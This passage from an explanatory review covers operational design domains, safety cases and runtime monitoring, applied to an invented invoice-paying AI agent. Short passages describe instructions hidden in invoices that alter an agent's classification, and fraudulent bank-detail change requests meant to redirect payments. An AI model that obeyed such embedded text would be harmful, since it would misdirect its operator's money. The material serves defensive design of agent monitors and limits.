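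Later work distinguishes more precisely between the described domain and the model's real one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the model may not have learned that sign because it appears in only a few training images. The model may also have failed to learn a European sign that appears in many training images, because of how its developers tuned the training. An expert's list would include both European signs. A domain drawn from the training images might leave out the rare sign but would include the common one.

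*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *model scope* for the inputs on which a model is acceptably accurate. A model can succeed on inputs unlike its training data and fail on similar ones, so a boundary around that data only approximates the model's scope.

Most of the practical progress has come from research on *error slices*, groups of similar inputs on which a model does unusually badly. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) starts with a list of attributes from a human description of the domain. CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text, labels each test image with these attributes. A search algorithm then looks for combinations of attributes with high error rates.

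The researchers tried this on a widely used image model and 202,599 celebrity portraits. The model recognised a person in 94.4% of the images but missed 69% of the women wearing hats, probably because it treated the hat as the main object. These women appeared in 1.5% of the images and accounted for about 18% of the errors. Based on CLIP's labels, which were unreliable, the error rate for this group appeared to be 38%. After the researchers corrected for CLIP's typical mistakes, their estimate rose to 61%.

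This method tests the model, as Ryan and McDermid wanted, but only on attributes that people have listed. It could not have found the weakness if nobody had put hats on the list. Other methods need no list because they group failures by a neural network's internal representations. Gannamaneni and colleagues tested three of these methods and found the groups hard to interpret. One method put 64% of the people the model had missed into a single group, which gives an engineer little idea of what to fix.

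A group of failures can also suggest the wrong cause. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that a model may do badly on a group of images found by an algorithm, yet do well on the full set of images with the feature that group appears to share. An engineer who saw ten failures on images with umbrellas might exclude umbrellas from the domain, even though the model did well on thousands of other images with umbrellas.

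Newer tools are designed to make the groups more trustworthy. *GH-ESD* (2025) describes a system that forms hypotheses about particular objects in an image and tests them statistically. It also introduces a benchmark of real failures annotated by experts. *CB-SLICE* (2026) reports tests in which each group consisted mostly of images with the same known kind of error.

Ryan and McDermid expected that translating between a model's numbers and the real world would be difficult, and it still is. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) used a language model to suggest risky driving situations and then reviewed the list by hand. It had to drop interactions at pedestrian crossings because its simple image signals could not identify them reliably. All these tools look for individual weak spots, but none draws a complete boundary around the conditions in which a model works, so whether the full proposal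 is feasible remains an open question.

### From past use to permission

The algorithm of Christensen and colleagues produces a description of observed use. An engineer who treats the result as a list of permitted conditions is relying on an argument like this one:

1. The system has operated in these conditions.
2. When it did, the outcomes were acceptable.
3. In these conditions and similar ones, future outcomes will be about as good as past ones.
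4. A system may operate wherever its outcomes will be acceptable.
5. Therefore, the system may operate in these conditions and similar ones.

The records of conditions support only the first premise. The argument also needs the second, which is about outcomes. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their domain reflects where data are dense, not which conditions are safe, so it includes any unsafe condition that appears in the records.

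An engineer who derived a domain from the invoice company's log would include the German invoices, because the clerks repeatedly gave them to the agent. The derived domain would then permit a use that the declared domain forbids, even though the agent fails on 8% of tasks outside its declared domain in the invented figures.

Recording outcomes as well, and marking every failure as an outside point, works when failures have a region of their own, like the rain that blinds the cameras. But suppose the agent handles two German invoices for 1,200 euros, paying one correctly and the other twice. If the log contains only language and amount, the two invoices are the same point. The algorithm doesn't allow a point to be both inside and outside, and Christensen and colleagues leave such conflicts to whoever manages the data. That person would have to decide whether an 8% failure rate is acceptable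 before the algorithm could run.

Rare harms make the second premise hard to support even when every recorded outcome was good. Like the 400-line invoices, they can be missing from a log by chance. A harm that occurs at random once in a million operations would be absent from 99% of logs with 10,000 entries. To rule out a rate of one in N or higher with 95% confidence, an engineer needs about 3N operations without the harm, or three million in this example.

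| To rule out a harm rate above | Operations needed with no harm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

Even if each of the 622,110 states in the vertical aviation data had been a separate encounter that ended well, the data would rule out only failure rates above roughly one in 200,000 encounters. If many of the states came from the same encounters, the data would support only a weaker limit.

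Each condition also has fewer records than the log as a whole. If 300 of the company's invoices are German and none has led to a very large loss, the company can rule out only a rate of such losses above 1 in 100 for German invoices, however many English ones it has processed. A boundary drawn around all the records would hide the difference in evidence between the two languages.

The third premise can fail because of a condition nobody recorded. If a senior accountant checked every payment during the agent's first year, a clean record from that year would not show how the agent performs unsupervised. Christensen and colleagues have not tested how their domains hold up when conditions change between development and operation. The premise also assumes that conditions close together on the chosen scales produce similar results. Ryan and McDermid's street art example is a reason to doubt this,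 since a painted wall and a plain one can match on every item in a list of roads and weather.

The fourth premise also does not always hold, because a developer may set limits for reasons other than performance. The invoice developer, for example, chose its limit of 5,000 euros to reduce its liability.

### Relations that experts miss

Defenders of data-driven domains can reply that the expert's list has a worse problem, because it can miss dependencies that nobody has stated. Christensen and colleagues argue that data can capture such dependencies even when they are complex, particularly in older systems that have no complete description. Suppose nobody had written down the speed rule for the car that BSI would allow to drive at 70 mph in the dry and 40 mph in rain, but the test drivers slowed down whenever it rained. The records would contain no case of 70 mph in heavy rain, so a domain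 drawn closely around them would exclude that combination, whereas separate ranges for speed and rainfall would allow it.

There is some evidence that the algorithm can do this. Christensen and colleagues tested it on narrow bands in which the permitted values of one parameter depended on the other.

| Relation between the parameters | Overlap with the true band, 1,000 anchors |
|---|---|
| None | 0.916 |
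| Moderate | 0.808 |
| Steep | 0.744 |

With only 100 anchors, the overlap was 0.187 for the moderate relation and 0.165 for the steep one. The algorithm can therefore recover a relation, but it needs many records. Part of the decline in the table may occur simply because the steeper bands are also thinner and leave less room for error. The algorithm also adjusts the width of its curves separately for each parameter, so they don't tilt to follow the band. When the researchers let the curves tilt, the overlap for the steep relation with 100 anchors rose to 0.244.

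A combination may be missing from the log for reasons unrelated to danger. Suppose all the company's German suppliers sell stationery, and none has ever sent an invoice above 2,000 euros. A domain drawn from the log would limit German invoices to about 2,000 euros, although the amount makes no difference to how well the agent reads German. This mistake is cautious, since at worst a clerk handles an invoice the agent could have managed. That defence is much weaker for what the log does contain, because a domain that captures every relation in the log also captures the clerks' habit of submitting German invoices.

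Christensen and colleagues offer the derived domain as one piece of evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment, and not as a replacement for experts. It may be most useful where it disagrees with the expert's description. If the expert permits conditions in which the system has never operated, as in two-fifths of the vertical aviation domain, engineers know where to test next. If the records include conditions that the expert excluded, someone should find out who is using the system in those conditions and why.

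The invoice company would find its German invoices this way, but not its photographs of crumpled invoices, because the log does not record image quality. A search for error slices might find those photographs if the developer's test set included some crumpled invoices.

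## Specifying the domain of an AI agent

The invoice company's log shows what staff give the agent, but someone still has to write down what the agent is for and when it should stop.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) was an early attempt to extend the ODD to AI systems in general, including models that can produce text or images for almost any purpose. Khlaaf, a safety engineer, wrote it in March 2023 for the security firm Trail of Bits and posted it to the preprint server arXiv in 2026.

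### Why each use needs its own assessment

Khlaaf's argument goes roughly like this:

1. The risk of a system depends on how severe its possible harms are and how likely they are. Both depend on who uses it, for what and where.
2. A general model has too many possible uses for anyone to work through the harms of all of them.
3. So nobody can assess a general model's risk until someone states its uses and conditions.
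4. Even when two uses share a risk, its causes and consequences can differ.
5. So each use needs its own assessment.

The first premise depends on distinguishing safety from doing what the designer intended. Khlaaf thinks AI developers often confuse the two. An agent that pays every invoice matching an order does what its developer intended, but it would also pay a forged invoice if the forger had copied the details of a real order. An assessor who checked only whether the agent follows its instructions could miss that harm.

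Khlaaf supports this conclusion with an example from aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements and have no standard assessment for "generic" vehicles. She argues that engineers can likewise assess a general model for one task without first working out how to evaluate it on every conceivable task.

The comparison is imperfect because a type certificate covers an aircraft design that many airlines fly on many routes, whereas a general model keeps the same design while its uses change. Aviation therefore supports assessing something specific, but not necessarily each use separately. Her other example fits better because a car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm.

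Separate assessments could also miss a flaw that every application inherits from the same model. In *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) therefore want reviewers to examine both the model and the application. They consider examining the application more pressing, because developers can now build one so quickly that they may skip quality checks. Khlaaf's argument is compatible with this, since it shows that each use must be assessed, but not that doing so is enough.

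### Five categories for finding hazards

Khlaaf divides an AI system's domain into five categories. They become columns in a hazard analysis, a table in which each row describes one way the system could cause harm. The table below shows her entry for a skin-cancer classifier next to an invented one for the invoice agent.

| Category | What it covers | Skin-cancer classifier | Invoice agent (invented) |
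|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use, such as health, law or finance | Human health | Finance |
| Users | People who use, build, own or supervise the system, or whose data it contains | End user | The clerk |
| Vector | The part of the system through which the harm arises, such as its data, code or interface | Training data | Input data |
| Protected characteristics | Traits such as race, age, disability and language | Race | Language |
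| Assets | Things the organisation could lose or damage, such as money, data or staff | Data | Money |

Each row also has columns for the hazard's source, trigger and effects. For the classifier, the source is training images that do not properly represent some groups, the trigger is its use on non-white skin, and the effect is a higher risk of missed cancers. For the invoice agent, the trigger could be the German note saying that the company has already paid, and the effect could be a second payment of 1,200 euros.

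Assessors then rate the harm's severity on four levels and its likely frequency on five. Khlaaf rates the classifier's hazard "critical" and "probable". The assessors choose measures to reduce the risk, rate it again, and repeat until they consider the system safe to deploy.

The categories can remind developers of people they might forget. Another of Khlaaf's rows concerns a worker who labels training data and has to read hateful material about their own gender identity. This harm occurs before anyone uses the product. For the invoice agent, the language column raises the question of whether German suppliers will wait longer to be paid than Irish ones.

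Khlaaf asks assessors to go through all the categories and consider how they interact, but they could not fill in every possible row. For a single application, choosing one of her entries from each of the other four categories gives about 36,000 combinations. She also leaves open how to estimate the likelihoods, because a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

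The categories also have no permitted ranges. A description such as "finance, clerk, input data, language, money" helps an engineer notice that German invoices might be a problem, but it doesn't help the engineer decide whether the agent may process them.

### Listing and measuring the conditions

Developers can use an ODD for an agent the way engineers use one for a car only if they can list the relevant conditions, the system can measure those conditions during operation, and the system has a safe way to stop.

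In 2024, Mock and colleagues called it "practically impossible" to construct an equivalent of the ODD for a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to many tasks. Such an equivalent would systematically describe the model's possible inputs. They still thought the idea could help engineers search for weak points in narrower AI systems.

A narrow task reduces the range of inputs an agent receives, but one that processes invoices can still encounter any text a sender writes in them. The developer also cannot list every step the agent will take. *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a World Economic Forum guide written with the consultancy Capgemini, describes agents as suitable when an organisation can define success without specifying every step. If a company could write out the whole procedure in advance, ordinary automation would be enough.

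Developers can often list an agent's possible actions instead if its tools are narrow. But the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that an agent that controls a computer and browser can take any action a person could take with them.

Some conditions are easy to measure, such as the amount on an invoice or the identity of the clerk who submitted it. Others are harder because the agent reads them from text that someone else wrote. An instruction hidden in an invoice, for example, could change how a language model classifies that invoice. Rain sensors do not have this problem, because rain cannot alter the sensor that measures it.

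Timing is another difficulty. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single check can establish that an agent is safe, because the necessary information arrives at different stages. Their example is a care robot that must visit three rooms. Checking its instructions can show that the plan respects the residents' rest periods. Only current sensor data can show that a room is closed for a clinical procedure, and only monitoring during the visit can show that a resident has stepped into the corridor.

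The invoice agent has similar stages. It can check the clerk's authority when the invoice arrives, but has to search the payment history to find out whether the company has already paid. It learns whether the bank has accepted an order only after sending it.

Even after the bank accepts the payment, the supplier may not have received the money. In *Agentic Problem Frames*, Park (2026) warns against assuming that "execution equals success". Park's example is a travel assistant that sends a booking request to an airline and then watches the user's email for the ticket. The developer of the invoice agent could likewise specify which record proves each condition and when the agent should check it.

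### Stopping halfway through a payment

The assumption that a safe stop exists causes the most trouble. Suppose the agent pays a 3,000-euro invoice by ordering a bank transfer and then marking the invoice as paid in the company's ledger. Something goes wrong and the agent stops.

| When the agent stops | Has the money left? | Ledger | What could happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ordering the transfer | No | Unpaid | The supplier waits until somebody notices |
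| After sending the order, before the bank replies | Unknown | Unpaid | Trying again could pay the supplier twice, while not trying again could leave it unpaid |
| After the bank confirms, before updating the ledger | Yes | Unpaid | A clerk sees an unpaid invoice and pays it again |

Reversing the two steps would not solve the problem. If the agent updated the ledger and then stopped before paying, the invoice would appear paid, and the company might not find out until the supplier complained.

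A car on a highway can usually keep driving until it reaches a shoulder. An agent's developer may have to create a similarly safe place to stop by putting the reversible steps first and the irreversible one last. Park's travel assistant makes temporary bookings and drafts payments, and the user then approves the itinerary. If the invoice agent only drafted payments, it could stop at any point and leave behind at most an unused draft.

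A person or another program would still have to carry out the draft, and could also stop halfway. The missing reply from the bank would be less dangerous if every order had a unique reference and the bank rejected a second order with the same reference, because the agent could then safely resend the order.

IMDA includes payments among the irreversible actions for which organisations should consider requiring human approval. It also warns that some actions are hard to reverse because they create obligations, as when an agent signs a contract. The company would still be bound by the contract even if it deleted the signed file.

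Stopping can also do harm if nobody takes over. An invoice in an unread queue will eventually be late and may incur a fee. A minimal risk condition is supposed to be stable, so for this agent it has to include a named person who receives the invoice and a deadline for dealing with it.

### Adding authority to the domain

Two AI agents in the same office may need very different permissions, whereas a car needs much the same controls wherever it drives. Later proposals therefore include an agent's authority in its domain, along with its operating conditions.

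Bensalem and colleagues describe five dimensions. The first three in the table resemble those of a vehicle's domain, and the other two reflect an agent's place in an organisation.

| Dimension | For a care robot | For the invoice agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Furniture and obstacles | Hardly applies |
| Perceptual | Light in the corridor | Legibility of the scan |
| Contextual | Rest periods and closed rooms | Days when the bank is shut |
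| Governance | Who may send the robot to a room | Who may approve a payment |
| Social | Privacy in bathrooms | Personal details on an invoice |

The perceptual row could have prompted the invoice developer to consider image quality. The physical row shows that the table was written with robots in mind.

They also vary how much freedom the agent has inside the domain. Their "autonomy envelope" consists of the agent's level of autonomy, the actions and tools it may use, and how long it may run before a checkpoint. For example, a robot in a dim corridor might continue at a lower speed. The invoice agent might keep drafting payments when the payment history is unavailable, but lose permission to schedule them.

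IMDA makes a similar distinction between an agent's *action-space*, which depends on its tools and permissions, and its *autonomy*, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people supervise it. A coding agent that may change any file but needs approval for every change has a large action-space and little autonomy. IMDA adds, as a rule of thumb, that people should not give an agent more authority than they have themselves. For example, a clerk who is not allowed to approve a 4,000-euro payment should not be able to approve it through an agent.

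The World Economic Forum suggests recording an agent's authority in an "Agent Capability and Authorization Profile". The profile sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. It also lists actions with serious consequences and states for each why it matters, whether it can be reversed, who must approve it and where to send problems. Organisations can add spending caps and must state which conditions put the agent outside its intended use.

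An organisation that uses the same agent in two workflows needs two profiles, much as Khlaaf would require two assessments. When one agent calls another, the second may do only what both are authorised to do. For example, a purchasing agent with a limit of 1,000 euros might ask the invoice agent, whose limit is just under 5,000, to pay an invoice for 3,000. The invoice agent should refuse, even though it could pay the same invoice for a clerk.

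Park describes an agent in the form of a job description, which sets out the agent's mission, its workplace, the scope of its authority, the information it needs and how to evaluate its work. In his second example, an agent that looks after industrial equipment may stop a dangerous machine immediately, because stopping is usually safe, but needs a manager's approval to restart it or pay for spare parts. The agent treats the machine as stopped only once a sensor reads zero revolutions per minute.

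Park also wants the agent to remember the cases people approved and use them as guidance. This could undermine the written limits. If clerks kept approving German invoices, the agent would build up apparently successful German cases.

### Guarantees from three layers

Bensalem and colleagues go further than a written description and propose a way to calculate how reliably an agent stays safe. They divide the checks into three layers, each with a contract that states what it assumes and what it guarantees:

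- The *user layer* assumes that an authorised person made the request, and guarantees that the plan follows that person's intent and the organisation's rules.
- The *operational layer* assumes an acceptable plan, and guarantees that the agent acts only inside its domain.
- The *functional layer* assumes that the agent is inside its domain, and guarantees that it carries out each action safely.

Let *p*ᵤ, *p*ₒ and *p*f be the probabilities that the three guarantees hold. The worst case is that the layers never fail at the same time, because then their failure rates add up. This gives a lower bound:

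Pr(safe) ≥ 1 − (1 − *p*ᵤ) − (1 − *p*ₒ) − (1 − *p*f) = *p*ᵤ + *p*ₒ + *p*f − 2.

If every layer holds 99% of the time, the agent is safe at least 97% of the time. At 90% each, the bound falls to 70%. At 60% each, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

To calculate the exact probability that all three layers hold, engineers would multiply the probability that the user layer holds, the probability that the operational layer holds when the user layer does, and the probability that the functional layer holds when the other two do. This is useful because they could estimate each probability separately.

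Another formula in the paper is meant to improve on the simple bound by adding back the chance that each pair of layers fails together, but it overstates safety when all three layers can fail together. Suppose all three layers fail on the same 10% of runs and only on those runs. The agent is then safe 90% of the time. The simple bound gives 70%, and each of the three pairs adds 10%, so the formula gives a guaranteed safety rate of 100%. The simple bound subtracts each triple failure three times instead of once, so the correction should add it back twice, but it adds it back three times.

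This case is plausible. The paper itself warns that if several layers use the same language model, a single weakness in that model could make them all fail together.

Nobody yet has reliable values to put into the formulas. Each step an agent takes depends on earlier steps, so its runs do not provide the independent samples that standard statistical methods need. Engineers would also have to re-estimate the probabilities whenever the developer replaced the model. The paper lists both problems as unsolved, and its worked figures are illustrative.

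### What organisations have tried

Khlaaf, Park, and Bensalem and colleagues illustrate their proposals with examples worked out on paper. Park says his two cases validate his framework, but he built neither agent and is looking for partners to test the framework in industry. The World Economic Forum based its profile on workshops and interviews, and reports no results from any organisation that has used it.

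IMDA's guidance comes closest to practice. IMDA revised it in May and June 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, and it includes accounts of agents that some of those companies use. The most detailed account is from Dayos, a software company that replaced its system for internal IT requests with an agent. Dayos scored each type of request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then sorted the requests into three tiers.

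| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them with the user, subject to an audit every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, live software releases | Nothing |

Dayos reports that the change took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but not how often the agent makes mistakes. Its classification of access requests as fully reversible also looks generous, because an engineer can withdraw access from the wrong person but cannot recover information that person has already read or copied.

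Other companies set tighter limits on agents. At Bank of Singapore, agents extract information from clients' documents and draft memos on the sources of the clients' wealth, but staff make every decision. By default, the drug company MSD confines agents in suppliers' software to those suppliers' own systems.

These accounts show that organisations can write limits of this kind and work within them, but not that the limits prevented harm, because none of the companies compares its agent with one that had looser limits.

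### A written domain for the invoice agent

The table below combines these ideas into a domain for the invoice agent. The details are invented. In a real case, the developer and the company would have to agree on them, since only the company knows its staff and suppliers.

| | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Match a supplier's invoice to an order and schedule one payment | Credit notes, refunds, changes to suppliers' bank details, job applications |
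| Inputs | The supplier's original document, in English and in euros, with up to 50 lines and every amount and account number legible | German invoices, translations, other currencies, blurred or badly creased photographs |
| Users | Clerks in the accounts department, with the senior accountant deciding on exceptions | Other staff, and other agents |
| Data | Orders, the supplier register and the payment history | Payroll, personnel files and email |
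| Tools | A document reader, a search tool for company records and a payment scheduler | A web browser, code execution and the bank's website |
| Spending authority | Under 5,000 euros per invoice and up to 10,000 euros per supplier per week, but only up to 1,000 euros for each of a new supplier's first three invoices | Larger sums, and any bank account that is not in the supplier register |
| Reversibility | Payments scheduled for the next working day, which a clerk can cancel until then | Instant transfers |
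| Handover to a person | Not needed if the invoice matches its order, the history shows no earlier payment and the scheduler confirms the new one | Required if any of these checks fails, or if anything else in this column applies |

When the agent hands an invoice over to a clerk, it schedules no further payment. It sends the clerk the invoice, the reason for stopping and a list of the steps it has already taken, including any payment the scheduler has not confirmed. The clerk has two working days to deal with the invoice.

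Several entries close loopholes in a simpler rule. If a supplier split a 12,000-euro bill into three 4,000-euro invoices to stay under the 5,000-euro limit, the weekly limit would stop the third. Requiring the original document excludes a German invoice that a clerk has run through a translation program. The lower limit for new suppliers makes one parameter depend on another, as when a car's speed limit is lower in rain.

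Properties that the table does not mention, such as the colour of the ink, do not affect whether an invoice is inside the domain.

"Legible" is the weakest entry, because two people could disagree about whether a photograph meets it. The developer could partly replace it with checks that the amount the agent reads matches the order and that the account number matches the supplier register. A misread account number would then usually lead to a handover instead of a payment to the wrong account.

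The table also cannot replace the company's other controls. If a dishonest employee registered a fake supplier and entered a fake order, the agent could pay the matching invoice without leaving its domain.

### What a tool list or a task description would miss

To save time, a company might write only a list of permitted tools or only a description of the task. Suppose the tool list contains the document reader, the search tool and a scheduler that accepts payments under 5,000 euros to registered accounts, and the task description is "process English-language supplier invoices under 5,000 euros". The next table shows what the list and the description would each allow on their own.

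| What the agent does | Tool list | Task description |
|---|---|---|
| Schedules a payment for a German invoice for 1,200 euros | Allows it | Forbids it |
| Reads job applications and ranks them | Allows it | Forbids it |
| Pays an English invoice by instant transfer on the bank's website | Forbids it | Allows it |
| Changes a supplier's bank details because an English invoice asks it to | Forbids it | Unclear |
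| Pays one supplier three English invoices for 4,000 euros in a week | Allows it | Allows it |
| Pays an English invoice that someone outside the accounts department submitted | Allows it | Allows it |

The tool list fails on the German invoice and the job applications because the agent would handle them with the same tools it uses for legitimate work. A document reader that opens invoices can also open CVs, so each tool call would look ordinary.

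The task description does not settle whether the agent may use an instant transfer, because it covers what the agent should achieve but not how. An agent with a browser could complete the task as described by making an instant transfer, which would leave the clerks no chance to cancel a mistake. The request to change a supplier's bank details is a worse problem. It arrives as part of an invoice, so an agent might reasonably treat the change as part of processing the invoice, and a fraudster would use the same kind of request to try to redirect the money.

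Using both lists would catch the first three cases and the change of bank details, but not the last two. Each of the three invoices is a permitted task, and each payment is a permitted use of the scheduler. The weekly total depends on all the payments together, so the company has to set a separate limit on it. The last case depends on who submitted the invoice, which neither list mentions.

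## Checking that a system stays within its domain

Once the invoice agent has a written domain, the company needs to check that the agent performs acceptably on every invoice the domain allows, and that each new invoice is inside the domain. Testers can mostly do the first check before anyone uses the agent. The second requires a *runtime monitor*, a component that checks during operation whether the system is still inside its domain.

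A company could succeed at keeping an agent within its domain and fail at making it work well there, or the other way around. With a perfect language check, the agent would never process a German invoice, but it might still misread English ones. If nothing stopped it from processing a German invoice, even an agent that reads every permitted invoice correctly would be handling a kind it hadn't been tested on.

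### Covering the domain with tests

*Coverage* is the share of a domain's conditions that the tests include. It depends on whether the tester counts single conditions or combinations. For example, if four properties of an invoice from an established supplier are each divided into three invented bands, all inside the domain, there are 12 single conditions and 81 combinations.

| Property | Low | Middle | High |
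|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Under 1,000 euros | 1,000 to 2,999 euros | 3,000 to 4,999 euros |
| Length | 1 to 5 lines | 6 to 20 lines | 21 to 50 lines |
| Document | Digital file | Scan | Clear photograph |
| Age of the matching order | Under a month | One to six months | Over six months |

Three test invoices can include every band once. Nine well-chosen invoices can include every pair of bands, such as a photograph with more than 20 lines. Covering every set of three bands takes 27 invoices, and covering every combination of four bands takes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81.

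Suppose the agent always skips a line when it reads a long photographed invoice. A tester who uses three invoices and pairs the bands at random has a one-in-three chance of including such an invoice, while the nine well-chosen invoices are certain to include one. But if the agent skips a line only when the amount is also above 3,000 euros, the chance of catching the mistake with the nine invoices falls to one in three, because they cover only 9 of the 27 combinations of length, format and amount.

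One test of each combination will also miss failures that happen only sometimes. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 100 takes about 300 invoices without a failure, so testing all 81 combinations this way would take about 24,300 invoices. The company would do better to spend most of its tests on combinations where a mistake costs a lot, and accept weaker evidence for the rest.

Developers can also plan for coverage of a model's domain when they train it. In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, Torens, Gupta and colleagues describe a model that looks for other aircraft to avoid collisions. They sampled values for every parameter in its domain and trained it on the resulting scenes, rendered in a flight simulator. This makes gaps in the training data less likely, at least for those parameters. The developers would still have to test the model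 on separate images, preferably including real ones, because a simulator leaves out whatever its programmers did not model.

### What a safety case can claim

Test results become part of a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. Because a safety case covers a given use in a given environment, its claims are conditional. The invoice developer can claim that if an invoice is inside the domain, the agent gets it wrong at most 0.5% of the time, without having to claim that the agent is safe in general.

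That claim is useless to the company without another one, about how often the agent processes invoices from outside the domain. Let *f* be the failure rate inside the domain and *q* the share of processed invoices that come from outside. Even if the agent fails on every outside invoice,

overall failure rate ≤ *f* + *q*.

If *f* is 0.5% and *q* is 0.7%, the agent fails on at most 1.2% of the invoices it processes. The developer can guarantee this without testing the agent on German invoices. If there were no monitor and *q* were 6%, as in the invented log, the guaranteed maximum would rise to 6.5%, and the developer would need evidence about German invoices to lower it.

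Lee and colleagues explain why such claims are harder to support for AI than for aircraft or nuclear plants. Traditional safety cases rely on a fixed design, clear system boundaries and components that give the same output for the same input. Developers discover many of an AI model's capabilities only after training, and the model's behaviour varies with its prompt. A company may also build its product on another firm's model, which that firm can update without notice. A claim about the invoice agent should therefore name the model version, instructions and tools that the testers used.

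Some claims are comparative, such as that the agent pays invoices twice no more often than the clerks did. These are easier to test, but Lee and colleagues point out that many of the human or automated systems used as baselines never had formal certification. If the clerks paid many invoices twice, matching them would be a low standard.

A conditional claim also assumes that the system is working properly. *Adaptive Operational Design Domain* (Mut, Sauter and colleagues, 2024), a presentation from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a domain that shrinks when a fault reduces what the system can do. In its example, a car can brake with up to 3 kilonewtons of force, and its domain requires up to 2. The domain can stay the same if a fault cuts the maximum to 2.3 kilonewtons, but it has to shrink if the maximum falls to 1.5, which in practice means the car must drive more slowly.

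The presentation describes the loss of speed as proportional to the loss of braking force, but it also gives the standard formula for stopping distance, in which distance depends on the square of the speed. By that formula, a car that loses half its braking force could keep the same stopping distance by slowing from 20 metres a second to about 14, rather than to 10. A monitor that used the proportional rule would be safe but would slow the car more than necessary.

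### From a domain model to a monitor

Engineers can generate a monitor directly from a formal description of the domain. Torens and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center and Clausthal University of Technology, did this in five steps:

1. In a graphical tool, engineers build a tree of everything relevant to the flight, with branches for the environment, static objects and moving objects. Its ranges describe the operational domain of the whole aircraft. The engineers then select narrower ranges as the ODD of the machine-learning component.
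2. The tool exports the ODD as a structured text file with a lower and an upper bound for each parameter. Engineers can add warning bounds just inside the limits. For a drone that may fly at 20 to 50 metres, they set warnings at 25 and 45.
3. A script converts each bound into a *trigger* in RTLola, a formal language for monitoring streams of data. One trigger, for example, fires when the altitude falls below the lower bound.
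4. An engineer matches each parameter in the model to a field in the aircraft's log. The script cannot do this alone, because the drone's software records "Altitude" under the name "alt", in one of dozens of files.
5. RTLola reads the log and reports each violation. Engineers can also compile the same specification and run it on board during a flight.

The matching step must account for differences in units and reference height. The drone's domain gives its altitude in metres above the ground, but its log gives millimetres above sea level. The triggers in the published example fire below 200 metres and above 230, which fits a landing site 180 metres above sea level. If the limits were not adjusted for the site's elevation, the monitor would report a violation even when the drone hovered at a permitted 30 metres. Torens and colleagues also suggest having RTLola treat the first altitude in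 the log as zero, although that would shift both limits if the recording began in mid-air.

They tried the method on two machine-learning components.

| | Detecting people | Detecting aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | A drone standing in for an air taxi | A simulated 737-200 |
| Task | Spot people on the landing site | Spot other aircraft to avoid near collisions |
| Altitude | 20 to 50 metres | 10,000 to 15,000 feet |
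| Speed | 0 to 10 metres a second | 300 to 430 miles an hour |
| Pitch and roll | Up to 10 degrees either way | Up to 10 degrees either way |
| Source of the logs | Real test flights | Simulated flights |

In a log from the real flights, the monitor found a point where the drone had broken its altitude limit. The monitor also worked in simulated flights, where the researchers started the aircraft inside its domain and then changed the autopilot's targets to push it out. These trials show that the translation from model to monitor works, but they are a weak test of detection, since comparing an altitude with a number is easy once the units are right.

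It is harder to tell whether these are the right numbers to compare. The drone's limits come from the conditions in which the team recorded the training images. People look too small from above 50 metres and too large from below 20, fast flight can reduce image quality, and tilting the drone changes the perspective. Torens and colleagues mention time of day and image brightness as further properties but do not model them. A drone at 30 metres in near darkness would therefore not set off a trigger, even if the landing site were barely visible in its camera images.

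An aircraft can measure its altitude, but it has no sensor for conditions such as "cloudy" or "urban". These are human concepts that engineers have to define through other measurements, as ASAM does for heavy rain. For the weather, they might also rely on an outside service. If a sensor fails, the monitor cannot establish whether the aircraft is inside its domain, so nobody can safely rely on the machine-learning component. A monitor therefore needs an "unknown" result, which it should treat like "outside".

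### Exact checks and judgements for agents

For an AI agent, a monitor can sit between the model and its tools and check each tool call before it takes effect. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a small language for writing such checks. Each rule specifies an event, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The event is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. The transfer to the son goes through, but a transfer to a new colleague called Bob would need the user's approval.

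A rule could block the invoice agent from paying any account that is not in the supplier register. Other limits in its domain are harder to put into code.

| Limit | What the monitor compares | Is the check exact? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The tool's name with the permitted list | Yes |
| Amount | The payment with the limits per invoice and per week | Yes, for the payment, although the agent may have misread the invoice |
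| Recipient | The account number with the supplier register | Yes, if the register is correct |
| Data source | The requested file with the agent's permissions | Yes |
| Language | The text with typical English | Nearly, although an English invoice can contain a German note |
| Legibility | The image with examples of clear and unclear ones | No |
| Task | The clerk's request with the description of the job | No |

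The last row causes the most trouble. A supplier might send a credit note headed "invoice adjustment", or a clerk might ask the agent to "deal with these" and attach a folder that contains two CVs. A person or another model has to interpret the request to know whether it is in scope.

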